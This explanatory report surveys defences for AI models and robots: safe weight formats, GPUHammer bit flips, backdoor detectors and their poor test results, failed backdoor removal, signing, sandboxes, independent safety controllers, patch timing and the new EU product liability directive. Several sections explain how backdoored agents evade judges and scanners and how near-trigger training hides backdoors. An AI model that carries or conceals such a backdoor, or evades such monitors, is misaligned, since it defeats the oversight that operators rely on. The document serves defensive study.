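Safer formats are a better solution than scanning. Hugging Face's Safetensors format stores the weights and a short header, and opening a file in this format does not run code from it. Recent versions of PyTorch, a widely used library for building models, also restrict by default what a pickle file can do. But developers still have old files to convert, and some models come with separate programs that the user has to run. A safe format also does not protect against a backdoor in the weights, because the altered weights are still valid numbers.

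### Flipped bits in a graphics processor

In 2025, Chris Lin, Joyce Qu and Gururaj Saileshwar of the University of Toronto damaged a model by flipping bits in memory, without changing the model's file. Their attack, GPUHammer, relies on an effect called Rowhammer, in which rapidly and repeatedly reading one row of memory cells can disturb neighbouring rows and flip a bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The researchers produced eight such flips on an NVIDIA A6000 graphics processor. A single flip in the right place cut an image classifier's accuracy from about 80% to 0.1%.

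One bit can do this much damage because of how computers store fractions. In a common 16-bit format, five bits hold an exponent. Changing the highest of these from 0 to 1 multiplies a small number by 2^16, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655 and overwhelms the other numbers in the calculation.

The attacker had to run a program on the same graphics processor as the victim, which is possible when a cloud company shares one processor among several customers. The attacker also had to get the victim's weights stored in a vulnerable part of its memory. The processor's error correction had to be off, which was the default for this processor. Error correction repairs single bit flips, but it uses 6.25% of the memory and can slow an AI model by up to 10%.

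GPUHammer causes a malfunction that ends when the operator reloads the model. Planting a backdoor would take many more bit flips, all in the right places. Adnan Rakin and colleagues calculated in 2020 that 84 would be enough for a small image classifier.

### Detecting a backdoor

Boisvert and colleagues tested programs that screen training data, AI models that judge an agent's actions, and Watch the Weights, a method that looks for unusual activity inside the model. The table gives the share of malicious cases each detected, followed by the share of harmless cases each wrongly flagged.

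| Method | What it checked | Websites: detected, false alarms | Customer service: detected, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | Altered recordings | 7.5%, 9.3% | 7.8%, 51.8% |
| AprielGuard | Recordings from poisoned pages and tools | 69.3%, 0% | 9.7%, 6.5% |
| GPT-5 nano | The agent's actions | 89.1%, 0% | 87.5%, 59.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | The agent's actions | 100%, 0% | 0%, 89.2% |
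| Watch the Weights | Activity inside the model | 100%, 100% | 100%, 97% |

Watch the Weights caught every attack because it flagged nearly everything. AprielGuard's result on websites looks much better, but it would still have left more than 300 poisoned recordings in the training data, and 225 were enough to have some effect in the direct attack.

As a judge, GPT-5 mini performed perfectly on websites but was useless in customer service. The harmful action was a call to an outside server. Such calls are legitimate in many jobs, so a judge needs the context of the user's request and the agent's earlier steps to recognize a harmful one. Customer-service agents also routinely handle addresses and card numbers, which triggered many of GPT-OSS-Safeguard's false alarms.

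Checking a robot's instructions for triggers is even less promising. Liu and colleagues tried ONION, a filter that deletes words if a sentence reads more naturally without them. At its usual setting, it caught 4 of the 148 instructions that contained triggers and altered 29 of the 37 clean ones. They also used OpenAI's Codex to check each instruction for tampering, and it flagged none of the 185. The trigger phrases are harmless in themselves, so the instruction alone gives little sign of tampering.

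In February 2026, Microsoft presented a scanner that looks for backdoors in the model itself. Language models memorise some of their training data, and a backdoored model tends to repeat its poisoned examples when prompted with the markers that separate the parts of a chat. The scanner collects this text and tests fragments of it as possible triggers. A real trigger draws most of the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each part of the input influences the next token. The trigger also makes the output nearly certain, whereas a normal prompt allows many answers. Because partial triggers often work, the scanner doesn't have to recover the exact phrase.

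Microsoft tested the scanner on language models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. The scanner needs access to the weights and works best when the trigger always produces the same response, so it might suit a coding agent with one hidden command. Microsoft has not tried it on models that process images, such as those in *TrapVLA*. Al Nahian and colleagues argue that spreading a backdoor over many triggers weakens the signals that such defences rely on, but they left a formal study of defences for later.

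Microsoft's announcement describes the scanner's false-alarm rate as low but gives no figure. The figure matters a great deal for a site that hosts many models. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 100,000 models have a backdoor, and that a scanner catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. It would flag 90 backdoored models and 999 clean ones, so only about 8% of its warnings would be correct. Any scanner would have this problem when backdoors are rare.

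Banerjee also suggests that a developer who still has the training data run all of it through the finished model and watch for misbehaviour, since poisoned examples usually contain the trigger. This takes a lot of computing power, and it fails if the attacker deleted the poisoned examples after training.

Some backdoors have triggers that never appear in the training data. Banerjee describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on examples that matched the good Terminator from the second film. When they told the model the year was 1984, it adopted the goals of the evil Terminator from the first film.

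### Removing a backdoor

Further training on clean data, the obvious remedy for a backdoor, has worked poorly in tests. When Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored customer-service model on up to 5,000 clean examples, the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. In their website tests, they fine-tuned on a clean version of the data they had earlier poisoned, and the attack still succeeded every time. Anthropic found in 2024 that standard safety training also failed to remove backdoors from its test models.

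The training objective helps explain these failures. Clean examples contain no trigger, so training on them affects the first half of the formula but does little to change the second. However, *Malice in Agentland* tested unusually strong backdoors, created by poisoning a quarter or half of the earlier training data. A weaker backdoor might be easier to remove.

A developer who knows the trigger can add training examples that pair it with the right answer, so a scanner that recovers triggers is more useful than one that only detects a backdoor. Guessing at the trigger can backfire. Anthropic found that training against prompts that only resembled the trigger could teach a model to recognise the real one more precisely, which hid the backdoor better.

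### Signing models

If a developer has a clean copy of the model, replacing the suspect one is safer than repairing it. Developers can sign a model file as they would any software update. Checking the signature helps to identify the clean copy and would reveal a Lazarus edit made after signing, no matter how few neurons it changed.

Banerjee recommends going further, with signed records of how a developer trained each model and on what data, and a hash from every stage. He also wants operators to check the weights they are running against a reference hash regularly, because an intruder could replace the model after installation. A check that covers only the file on disk will miss a bit flipped in memory.

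Signatures also have to cover the adapters. In *MuTRAP*, the backdoor was in the robot's soft prompt, so the large model on the server would have passed every check.

Signing gives the least protection against poisoned data. The 250 documents would enter a model before its developer had anything to sign, and an attacker who publishes a fine-tuned model can sign it too. If somebody later discovers a poisoned source, a signed record of the training data can still help developers work out which of their models were trained on that source.

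## Isolation, safe fallback and the timing of updates

Defences such as signing and backdoor detection can fail, so a maker has to plan for an attacker who already controls part of the machine. The damage then depends on what that part can reach, whether anything outside the attacker's control can stop the machine, and how long known flaws stay open. Keeping that time short is difficult because the update that closes a flaw may itself be malicious.

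### Least privilege and sandboxes

Least privilege means giving each program and user only the permissions their work requires. The home robot's language model needs to choose where to drive and what to pick up. It doesn't need to change the speed limit, install programs or read the owner's bank emails, so the software around it shouldn't offer those functions. An attacker who takes over the model then gains only the model's permissions.

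Some permissions are much more dangerous in combination. An agent can leak private email only if it can both read the email and send data out. The EchoLeak attack on Copilot needed both abilities.

*Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a report from a security laboratory at the Chinese company Tencent, says that individuals and small teams often expose their own model servers to untrusted networks. If such a server has no login, a stranger can use its computing power and steal or poison its models. Some workflow tools will also run any program the stranger sends.

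A sandbox is a barrier that lets a program use only certain files, network addresses and system functions. The usual sandbox on servers is a container, which takes few computing resources to run because it shares the computer's kernel, the core of its operating system. However, a flaw in that kernel can let a program escape. The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and produced 948 working exploits, each of which gives root privileges to a program that had few rights. The total cost was $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per exploit.

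This was research, not an attack, and some of the exploits would probably fail inside a container that blocks the functions they need. The exploits also reproduce vulnerabilities that somebody had already found, so a fully updated kernel should resist most of them, but a robot whose sandbox runs on a two-year-old kernel has much less protection.

A virtual machine is a stronger barrier because it has its own kernel. But one program, the hypervisor, runs all the virtual machines on a computer, so a breach of the hypervisor can affect them all. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of investigations by Google's security company Mandiant, describes attacks in which ransomware groups encrypted the hypervisor's storage and disabled every virtual machine on it at once. Mandiant recommends the strictest access limits for hypervisors, and backups that don't depend on a company's normal login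 system.

Stronger isolation also slows programs down. Google's gVisor places a second, smaller kernel between a program and the host's kernel. In 2019, researchers at the University of Wisconsin found that this made simple system calls 2.2 times slower and opening a file 216 times slower. Google has since reworked how gVisor handles files, so the second figure is probably out of date. The slowdown matters little for a model that spends its time calculating, but it could matter for a coding agent, which may open thousands of small files. CaMeL's main drawback was that it left some tasks unfinished.

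### Controllers that the AI can't overrule

An attacker may get around permissions and sandboxes, since both are software on the same computer. Engineers therefore give some machines a safety controller, a separate and much simpler computer that enforces fixed limits on speed, force or dose. The AI sends a command for a movement or dose, and the controller passes it on, reduces the amount or cuts the power.

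As with the limits on remote commands, this works only if the controller has its own sensors, direct control of the motors' power, and a program that nobody can change over the network. Large plants also put their safety functions on a separate network. Some connect it to the rest of the plant through a data diode, a device whose hardware lets data travel in only one direction, so the safety network can send out readings but can't receive commands.

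The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, shows the value of a separate limit. Its maker replaced the hardware safety locks of an earlier model with software checks, and between 1985 and 1987 programming errors caused six known massive overdoses without any attacker being involved. The earlier model had some of the same errors, but its locks had kept them from harming anyone.

Attackers have targeted safety controllers too. In 2017, intruders at a Saudi petrochemical plant used malicious software, now known as Triton, to reprogram the controllers that shut the plant down in an emergency. A physical key switch could have isolated the controllers and probably blocked the attack, but someone had carelessly left it in the programming position. The attackers exposed themselves by making a mistake that caused the controllers to shut down the plant.

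### A hijacked home robot

Suppose that the home robot weighs 40 kg and its motors can drive it at 1.5 metres per second. An attacker has full control of its AI, but a separate controller caps the speed at 0.5 metres per second. The controller also brakes when its own scanner detects an obstacle. If the robot travels at speed v, takes t seconds to react and brakes at a rate a, its stopping distance is

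v·t + v² ÷ 2a

With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking of 1 metre per second squared, the robot needs about 23 cm to stop from 0.5 metres per second, and 1.43 metres to stop from 1.5 metres per second. If somebody steps out half a metre ahead, the slower robot stops in time, but the faster one hits them at nearly 1.4 metres per second. Capping the speed at 0.5 metres per second also reduces the robot's kinetic energy from 45 joules to 5. However, the robot then takes three times as long to cross a room, even if nobody ever attacks it.

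The controller also cuts power to the arm when it pushes with more than 50 newtons, roughly the weight of 5 kg.

| Attacker's command | What the controller does | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Drive into someone | Caps the speed and brakes | A slow bump if the scanner misses them, such as a child's hand above its beam |
| Press on someone's arm | Cuts power above 50 newtons | A cut or burn if the gripper is holding a knife or a hot pan |
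| Stay in a doorway | Nothing | A blocked exit until someone moves the robot |
| Unlock the front door | Nothing | A burglary |
| Film the bedroom | Nothing | Loss of privacy |
| Put pills in the wrong box | Nothing | Possible poisoning |

The knife is a problem because the controller measures force, not pressure. A force of 50 newtons exerts mild pressure through a blunt gripper with an area of 20 square centimetres, but 2,000 times as much through a knife point of one square millimetre. A lower force limit would help a little, but the robot could no longer lift a full saucepan.

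The last three harms in the table involve only slow, gentle movements or no movement. Least privilege deals with two of them, since the door lock can require confirmation from the owner's phone and the camera can have a shutter. Harm from moving pills is harder to prevent, because a robot that tidies must be able to move small objects, and whether moving a box is harmful depends on what is in it. The owner could keep medicines in a locked cupboard, which restricts the robot's surroundings rather than the robot.

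Little published evidence shows how well such limits hold when someone has taken over a robot's AI. Baek and colleagues reviewed 66 studies of agent security and listed the risks of attacks with physical effects among the open research questions.

### When stopping is dangerous

A controller that rejects a command needs something safe to do instead. A robot vacuum can switch off. A drone has to land first, and a car in the fast lane should reach the side of the road. An infusion pump that stops may deprive a patient of a vital drug, so it might continue at the last dose a nurse confirmed.

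A fallback can cause injury even when nobody has attacked the system. In San Francisco in October 2023, a driverless car operated by the company Cruise struck a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The Cruise car stopped, but its software misjudged the type of collision and began to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres. Pulling over is usually sensible after a minor collision, but it was dangerous here because the pedestrian was under the car, which the software had not detected.

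Attackers can also trigger a fallback. If a delivery robot stops whenever its sensors disagree, anyone with a suitable laser can strand it. Stopping is still much better than continuing to drive, but the maker has to decide who can restart the robot and how quickly someone can reach it.

### Disconnecting the machine

The owner of a disconnected robot loses remote control, new maps and remote diagnosis, and the maker can no longer stop a dangerous machine remotely. These losses are small for a robot vacuum, but a home robot whose language model runs on the maker's servers would lose most of its abilities.

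Offline machines still receive files and connect to devices. Someone brings a map on a USB stick, a technician plugs in a laptop, or a replacement part arrives with firmware already in it. A disconnected robot with a camera can still read signs and QR codes. The Stuxnet worm, which researchers discovered in 2010, could spread on USB sticks and reached the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, whose control network had no internet connection. It altered the speed of the centrifuges while the operators' screens showed normal readings, so the attack modified the system's features in a way that hid the malfunction.

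Disconnection presumably also slows repairs, because someone has to carry updates to each machine, and repairs are already slow. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* quotes figures from the telecoms company Verizon on the flaws that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists as under attack. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a full fix was 43 days.

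A flaw that attackers can reach only through the internet does little harm while a machine is offline. But if the owner reconnects the machine, perhaps briefly to download a map, attackers can exploit years of published flaws that remain unpatched. Isolation is therefore better used alongside updates than instead of them. Lionel Litty of Menlo Security, which sells isolation software, argued in Computer Weekly for using containment as well as updates.

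### How fast attackers exploit flaws

An update that repairs a flaw also helps attackers find it, because they can compare the old and new versions of the program. Owners who haven't installed the update are at greater risk than before.

Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives Google's figures for the average time between a patch and the first exploitation: 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. A negative number means that attacks began before the patch existed. Patching quickly is still useful because more attackers often arrive later. At least two groups exploited one flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint before the patches in July 2025, and three more did so afterwards. The average also covers only the few flaws that somebody exploited.

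*Google* (Greig, 2026), a news report on a study by Google's threat researchers, shows how rarely attackers exploit disclosed flaws. The researchers counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August 2026, already more than the 127 in all of 2025. Over the same months, new disclosures rose from 5,045 a month to 10,740. CISA counted more than 67,000 new flaws by September, so attackers were known to have exploited about 0.2% of them.

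Attackers can act very quickly once they choose a flaw. An AI research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's software, and Google saw one group exploit it within four days of its disclosure and five more groups within a week. In July 2026, the security company Patchstack recorded attempts to exploit a WordPress flaw about 90 minutes after the repaired version came out.

*The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article in an investment firm's newsletter, describes a real attack that AI agents mostly carried out. At the end of August, one person directed a few hundred agents at a print-management server with two flaws that were four days old. The agents used a cheap open-weight model to write the exploits and broke into their first victim in under four hours. The campaign compromised 395 organisations, about half of them schools, in 48 countries. Any school that waited a week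 to install the fix would have been exposed.

The need for human skill is shrinking too. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reports on a framework that turns patches into exploits with no human in the loop. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose agents found a flaw before the patch was public, with only a rough idea of what the flaw was about. This is a single anecdote, but if it is typical, keeping a flaw's details secret until the patch is ready will protect people much less than it used to.

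### How fast people find poisoned releases

Waiting before installing a new release helps because somebody usually notices a malicious one within hours. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructs 12 attacks from 2018 to 2026 in which someone used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of real packages. The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, and none with a known removal time stayed up for more than 2.5 days. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of them, and a seven-day wait would have kept out 40. The removal time of the remaining release is unknown.

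The sample leaves out attacks that nobody has detected or documented. Some of the known exceptions are serious. The backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool used in many Linux systems, was public for about a month in 2024 before an engineer noticed that logins had slowed slightly. The malicious Paperclip skills also stayed available for weeks.

Waiting also works better than the package manager pnpm's optional rule of refusing a release with weaker provenance than an earlier version of the same package. Santos-Grueiro found that this rule would have flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases. The rule also stopped 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages from installing, 14 of them because it blocked a single security fix that a maintainer had published by hand.

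### What agencies and package managers recommend

Waiting periods have spread quickly. According to *package managers need to cool down* (2026), the update tool Renovate now applies a three-day wait to npm packages in its recommended settings. Since version 11, pnpm waits one day by default, although it accepts a newer release if no older one fits. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that only 135 of 1,462 popular projects using Dependabot, GitHub's update tool, had adopted its waiting period in the first ten months. Most of those that set a general delay chose seven days. Many had acted on a warning from a security checker, so seven days may be more of a convention than a considered choice.

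Security agencies seem to give contradictory advice on when to install updates. In April 2026, after an attacker published malicious versions of the popular package axios, CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise Impacts Axios Node Package Manager* (2026) recommended that organisations using axios install only npm packages at least seven days old. In June, CISA (2026) ordered US federal agencies to repair the most dangerous flaws faster. They must do so within three days if the affected system is exposed to the public and attackers already exploit the flaw, can automate the attack and can use it to gain control of the system.

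The two recommendations mostly apply to different updates. At one large agency that CISA examined, 1% of flaws fell under the three-day deadline, and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. Tod Beardsley, a former head of CISA's list of exploited flaws, expects the deadline to apply often and doubts that over a hundred agencies can meet it. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for US agencies, is making matching rules mandatory by 7 December.

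Britain's National Cyber Security Centre leans towards updating quickly. In May it warned of a "patch wave" as AI uncovers old flaws. SQ Magazine's *NCSC Warns UK to Prepare for AI-Driven Patch Wave* says the centre recommended updating by default, with automatic updates for embedded devices too. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* adds that organisations should begin with the systems outsiders can reach.

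### How long to wait

A simple model shows when each kind of advice makes sense. Suppose that an owner waits d days before installing an update. Let h be the chance per day that someone exploits the unpatched flaw, π the chance that the release is poisoned, and λ the daily rate at which people detect poisoned releases and get them withdrawn. A poisoned release is still available after d days with probability e^(−λd), so the total risk is approximately

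h·d + π·e^(−λd)

Each extra day of waiting adds h to the risk from the flaw and lowers the risk from poisoning. The total is smallest when the two changes cancel, which happens when h = πλ·e^(−λd). Solving for d gives

d = ln(πλ ÷ h) ÷ λ

If this is negative, the owner should install the update at once. The model assumes that both harms are equally bad.

For example, if π = 0.0001 and λ = 2, the best delay is about 1.5 days for a flaw that attackers have mostly ignored (h = 0.00001) and zero for one under active attack (h = 0.001). The table shows how many of 100,000 machines would be harmed.

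| Delay | Mostly ignored flaw | Flaw under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| 1.5 days | 2 | 150 |
| 3 days | 3 | 300 |
| 7 days | 7 | 700 |

Compared with no wait, a fixed seven-day wait is slightly better for the ignored flaw and far worse for the other. With these values of π and λ, an owner should install at once whenever h is above 0.02% a day. A sensible policy therefore delays routine updates and installs urgent repairs immediately, but someone has to judge which updates are urgent, and an attacker could label a poisoned release as a security fix.

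The value of λ has some support, since five of Santos-Grueiro's 41 releases (12%) lasted more than a day, close to the 14% expected at a rate of 2 per day. But a median of 3.1 hours implies a rate above 5 per day. Evidently people find most poisoned releases very quickly and a few much more slowly, so a constant rate is only a rough fit. The values of π and h are invented.

The slow cases are the main argument for waiting seven days rather than one. In the reconstructed attacks, the six extra days would have kept out four more of the 41 releases. With π = 0.0001, this lowers the risk by about 0.00001, while six more days with the mostly ignored flaw add 0.00006. The longer wait is therefore worthwhile only if poisoning is more than about six times as harmful as exploitation, which is plausible for a developer's computer that stores many passwords but less plausible for a robot vacuum.

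Under the formula, the best delay grows slowly as h falls. Taking a machine offline might reduce h to a hundredth of its value, which would lengthen the best delay from 1.5 days to 3.8. Under the model, an update that repairs nothing could wait forever. In practice, though, an owner who skips many updates may find the next urgent one hard to install, because too much has changed in between.

The model also treats λ as independent of what owners do. The malicious LiteLLM release was discovered because somebody had just installed it. If everyone waited a week, discoveries of this kind would come a week later, and only automated scanners and researchers would examine a release in the meantime. Waiting therefore protects an owner partly because others install sooner, though scanners may find enough malicious releases by themselves to make waiting worthwhile for everyone. An attacker can also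 write code that does nothing until the usual waiting period has passed.

Tampering can take far longer to detect in a robot maker's own updates than in public packages, because few outsiders examine the maker's updates. SolarWinds' customers ran its altered program for months. If λ is 0.01 and the other numbers stay the same, the best delay is zero even for the flaw that attackers mostly ignore, since a few days of waiting would reveal almost nothing. The maker is in a better position to wait than the owner because it can send an update to 1% of its robots and compare their behaviour with that of the others. It can then continue after a day or two, or after a few hours if attackers are already using the flaw that the update fixes.

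## Who answers for the damage in law

If someone hijacks a home robot and it breaks a visitor's wrist, the hijacker is to blame. But the police may never find the hijacker, so the visitor will probably seek compensation from the robot's maker, suppliers or owner. A new EU directive makes claims against makers easier for products first supplied from 9 December 2026. The directive covers only compensation. Other laws require makers to build safer products, and several of them take effect later.

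### Why the 1985 rules fitted open products badly

Under Directive 85/374/EEC, adopted in 1985, European producers pay for damage from defective products even if they were careful. The *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (Wolf Theiss, 2026) describes a regime designed for products that were mostly physical and worked on their own. Judges consider the safety that people could expect when the producer put the product into circulation, and a producer can escape liability by showing that the defect probably appeared later. These rules suit products that their makers don't change after sale, such as toasters. But a robot's maker may send it new code every month, and a faulty update in the third year creates a defect that didn't exist at the time of sale.

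It was also unclear whether software counted as a product. The 1985 definition covers movable things and electricity. Firmware inside a washing machine was part of the machine, but lawyers disagreed about programs that customers downloaded or used over the internet.

The victim also has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. After a breach, most of the evidence is in the maker's code and server records, and an attacker with root access may have erased the rest.

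### What the Expert Group proposed

The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies had named openness and vulnerability among the features that strain liability law. In 2019 it proposed that producers be liable for defects that appear after the sale, as long as they still control the updates. It also proposed denying them the development-risk defence, which lets a producer avoid liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect.

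The group wanted producers to build in logging where a record would typically be essential for finding out what went wrong, and where its cost and effect on privacy were acceptable. If there was no log, or the victim could not get reasonable access to it, a court would presume what the log should have proved unless the defendant disproved it. In the home robot example, the case might depend on a record of who changed the speed limit and when. But a detailed log of the robot's movements would also reveal a lot about the family's life, and it would help only if an intruder couldn't rewrite it.

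Under the proposals on proof, victims would normally still have to prove what caused their harm. But if a producer had broken a cybersecurity rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, the producer would have to disprove the defect, the causal link or its own fault.

The group also proposed strict liability for whoever operates risky technology in public places. For a delivery robot, the operator could be the shop that sends it out or the company that runs its software remotely, depending on which has more control over the risk. The EU has not adopted this proposal. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help victims with fault-based claims, but withdrew it in 2025 to simplify EU law, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

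### What the new directive changes

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) lists software as a product. Its recitals (the explanatory notes before the articles), which appear in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), say that this applies whether a program runs on the device or in the cloud, and that the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Information alone is not a product, but a digital service that a product needs for one of its functions, such as live traffic data for a navigation system, counts as a component if the maker supplies it or agrees to its supply.

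A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In judging this, courts must consider cybersecurity requirements relevant to safety, the effect of other devices likely to be connected to the product, and any ability it has to continue learning. A vulnerability can therefore make a robot defective even if all its motors work, but not every vulnerability does. All large programs have flaws, and releasing a better version doesn't by itself prove that the old one was defective.

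For liability, the maker's control over a product now matters as much as the date of sale. A product stays within that control while the maker can supply updates, directly or through another company. During that time, the maker can't escape liability by arguing that a defect arose after the sale if the cause was its software, an update, a connected service or the lack of an update needed for safety.

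This gives makers an odd incentive to build robots that can't receive updates. The directive doesn't oblige anyone to provide updates, and a maker whose robot can't receive them seems to avoid liability for failing to send any. The maker would still be liable for flaws present at the start, and a court might decide that a connected robot nobody can repair is unsafe by design. I don't expect many makers to take that risk.

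Victims also get help with proof. Someone with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court then presumes a defect in any of these situations:

- The maker fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use.

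The last of these suits a robot that suddenly drives into a wall better than one that works normally but with a raised speed limit. A broader rule covers harder cases. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely, and doesn't have to explain how the AI works. The maker can rebut all these presumptions.

A criminal's involvement doesn't reduce what the maker owes if the product was also defective, and the recitals give the example of a third party who exploits a vulnerability. The injured person's negligence can reduce the amount owed. If the maker is outside the EU, as Unitree is, the victim can claim from the importer or the maker's authorised representative. If there is neither, the victim can claim from the company that stores and ships the product.

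The directive covers only some kinds of damage, and only people can claim, not companies.

| Harm | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A hijacked robot breaks a visitor's wrist | Yes |
| It knocks over the family's television | Yes |
| It destroys itself by driving down the stairs | No, because the defective product itself is excluded |
| An attacker deletes private photos | Yes, if recovering them costs money or they are lost |
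| A worm deletes a developer's work files | No, because people use them professionally |
| A stranger watches through a vacuum's camera | Not for the loss of privacy alone, though data protection law may help |
| An airline cancels flights after a faulty update | No |

The criminals who attacked LiteLLM and Paperclip's users mainly wanted passwords and keys. Few of their victims would have had a claim under these rules.

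### The starting date and the late states

The directive applies to products first supplied on the EU market, or first used commercially, after 8 December 2026. The original text read "after 9 December", and the old rules covered only products supplied before that date, so neither would have covered a robot first supplied on 9 December. A correction in May 2026 fixed this.

A robot that reached a wholesaler before the changeover stays under the 1985 rules, even if a customer buys it afterwards. Claims normally expire ten years after a product's first supply, so those rules will matter until late 2036. A software update that substantially changes an older robot could bring it under the new rules, because the recitals treat such a robot as newly supplied.

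Each member state has to write the directive into its own law by 9 December. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Germany's parliament has since passed its law, on 8 October, and the law was in the official gazette by 27 October, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). At least four of the 27 states are therefore ready, and there may be more, since Reed Smith expected the Netherlands and Slovakia to act in the autumn. Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December.

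Delay in implementing the directive matters because an injured person generally can't invoke a directive directly against a private company. Courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and a state that implements it late may owe compensation. Still, for some months a visitor hurt in Vienna could have a harder case than one hurt by the same model in Munich.

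### A stranger exploits an unpatched robot

Suppose the home robot first reaches the German market in 2027. Two years later, a stranger uses a published flaw to raise its speed limit, and the robot breaks a visitor's wrist.

If the maker knew of the flaw and sent no repair, the visitor's claim is strong. The maker can't defend itself by blaming the stranger or by arguing that the danger became known only after the sale. The development-risk defence won't help, because it covers only flaws that nobody could have discovered at any time while the maker controlled the product, and somebody had already published this one.

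The case is less clear if the maker sent a repair and the owner ignored it. According to the recitals, a maker should not be liable for a missing update when the owner fails to install one. But if the flaw was in the code from the start, the visitor can argue that the robot was already defective when it was first supplied. The owner's carelessness doesn't reduce the visitor's claim, because only the fault of the injured person, or of someone they are responsible for, can reduce it. An owner who ignored the repair and then broke their own wrist might receive less or nothing. The visitor could also sue the owner for negligence under German law.

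### A poisoned update arrives from a supplier

Now suppose criminals break into the company that writes the robot's vision software. They add code that makes the software ignore people in the robot's path, and the maker signs the altered software and sends it to every customer.

The visitor can claim the full amount from either the maker or the supplier, because both are liable for a defective component that the maker built in. Neither can escape liability by proving it was careful. The two companies can then settle the cost between themselves, unless the supplier is a small firm and the maker agreed in their contract not to recover money from it. If the poisoned code came from a volunteer's free library, the volunteer is exempt, but the maker must still pay.

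The development-risk defence is more promising for the maker here. Courts will judge it by the most advanced knowledge available, not by what the maker knew. Outsiders found most of the poisoned packages of recent years within hours, so a maker would struggle to show that nobody could have found one. A maker might more easily show this for a backdoor in a model's weights, because most detection methods performed badly in tests. The directive's defence may therefore be most likely to shield makers from liability for the attacks that victims can do least about.

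If criminals use a stolen signing key to send the update themselves, the maker has not authorised it, so it may not count as within the maker's control. The visitor would probably argue instead that the robot was defective because one stolen key was enough to reprogram it. The text doesn't settle this.

### An owner fits an unlocking device

In the last version, the owner buys a module that removes the speed limit, much like the Tesla owners whom South Korean police referred to prosecutors.

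The maker now has a good defence, because the danger appeared after the sale and the maker never agreed to the change. Merely including a port that accepts such devices doesn't count as consent. But makers have to allow for foreseeable misuse. If thousands of people were already buying the module, the visitor could argue that a safe robot would have checked for a signed setting. If a court accepted that argument, the maker would owe the full amount, even if the owner was partly responsible for the accident.

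The module's seller is also a manufacturer, and a device that disables a safety limit is easy to call defective. Someone who publishes the code for free, outside any business, is exempt. The owner doesn't become a manufacturer by changing a robot for private use, but is still liable for negligence under national law. A company that substantially modified a robot and then rented it out would become a manufacturer.

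Tesla told owners that they were entirely liable for accidents with such devices. That may be right between Tesla and the owner in some cases, but under the directive a company can't limit its liability to an injured person, such as a pedestrian, through a contract, let alone through an email to the driver.

### Why compensation needs rules on prevention

The prospect of paying damages gives makers a reason to improve security, but often too weak a one. Suppose that better security for 100,000 robots costs €2 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a mass attack from 10% to 2%. An attack would injure 200 people, at €50,000 each, and cost every household €200 worth of privacy. The security measures prevent expected injuries worth

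0.08 × 200 × €50,000 = €0.8 million

and expected losses of privacy worth

0.08 × 100,000 × €200 = €1.6 million

The total, €2.4 million, is more than the measures cost. But if the maker has to pay only for the injuries, it saves money by skipping the measures. These figures are invented, but the same problem arises wherever the law leaves out part of the harm or the maker would go bankrupt before paying.

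Several laws therefore set security requirements directly.

| Rules | Start |
|---|---|
| UN Regulations 155 and 156, as applied in the EU | July 2022 for new types of vehicle, July 2024 for all new vehicles |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties | 11 September 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 15, for high-risk uses listed in the Act | 2 December 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, most other duties | 11 December 2027 |
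| AI Act, Article 15, for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most products with a data connection, apart from some with their own rules, such as cars and medical devices. Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026) lists the Act's reporting duties among the main changes of the third quarter. A maker that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours and give details within 72 hours. This duty wouldn't have covered the Shark vacuum flaw when a researcher found it, because nobody was known to be exploiting it.

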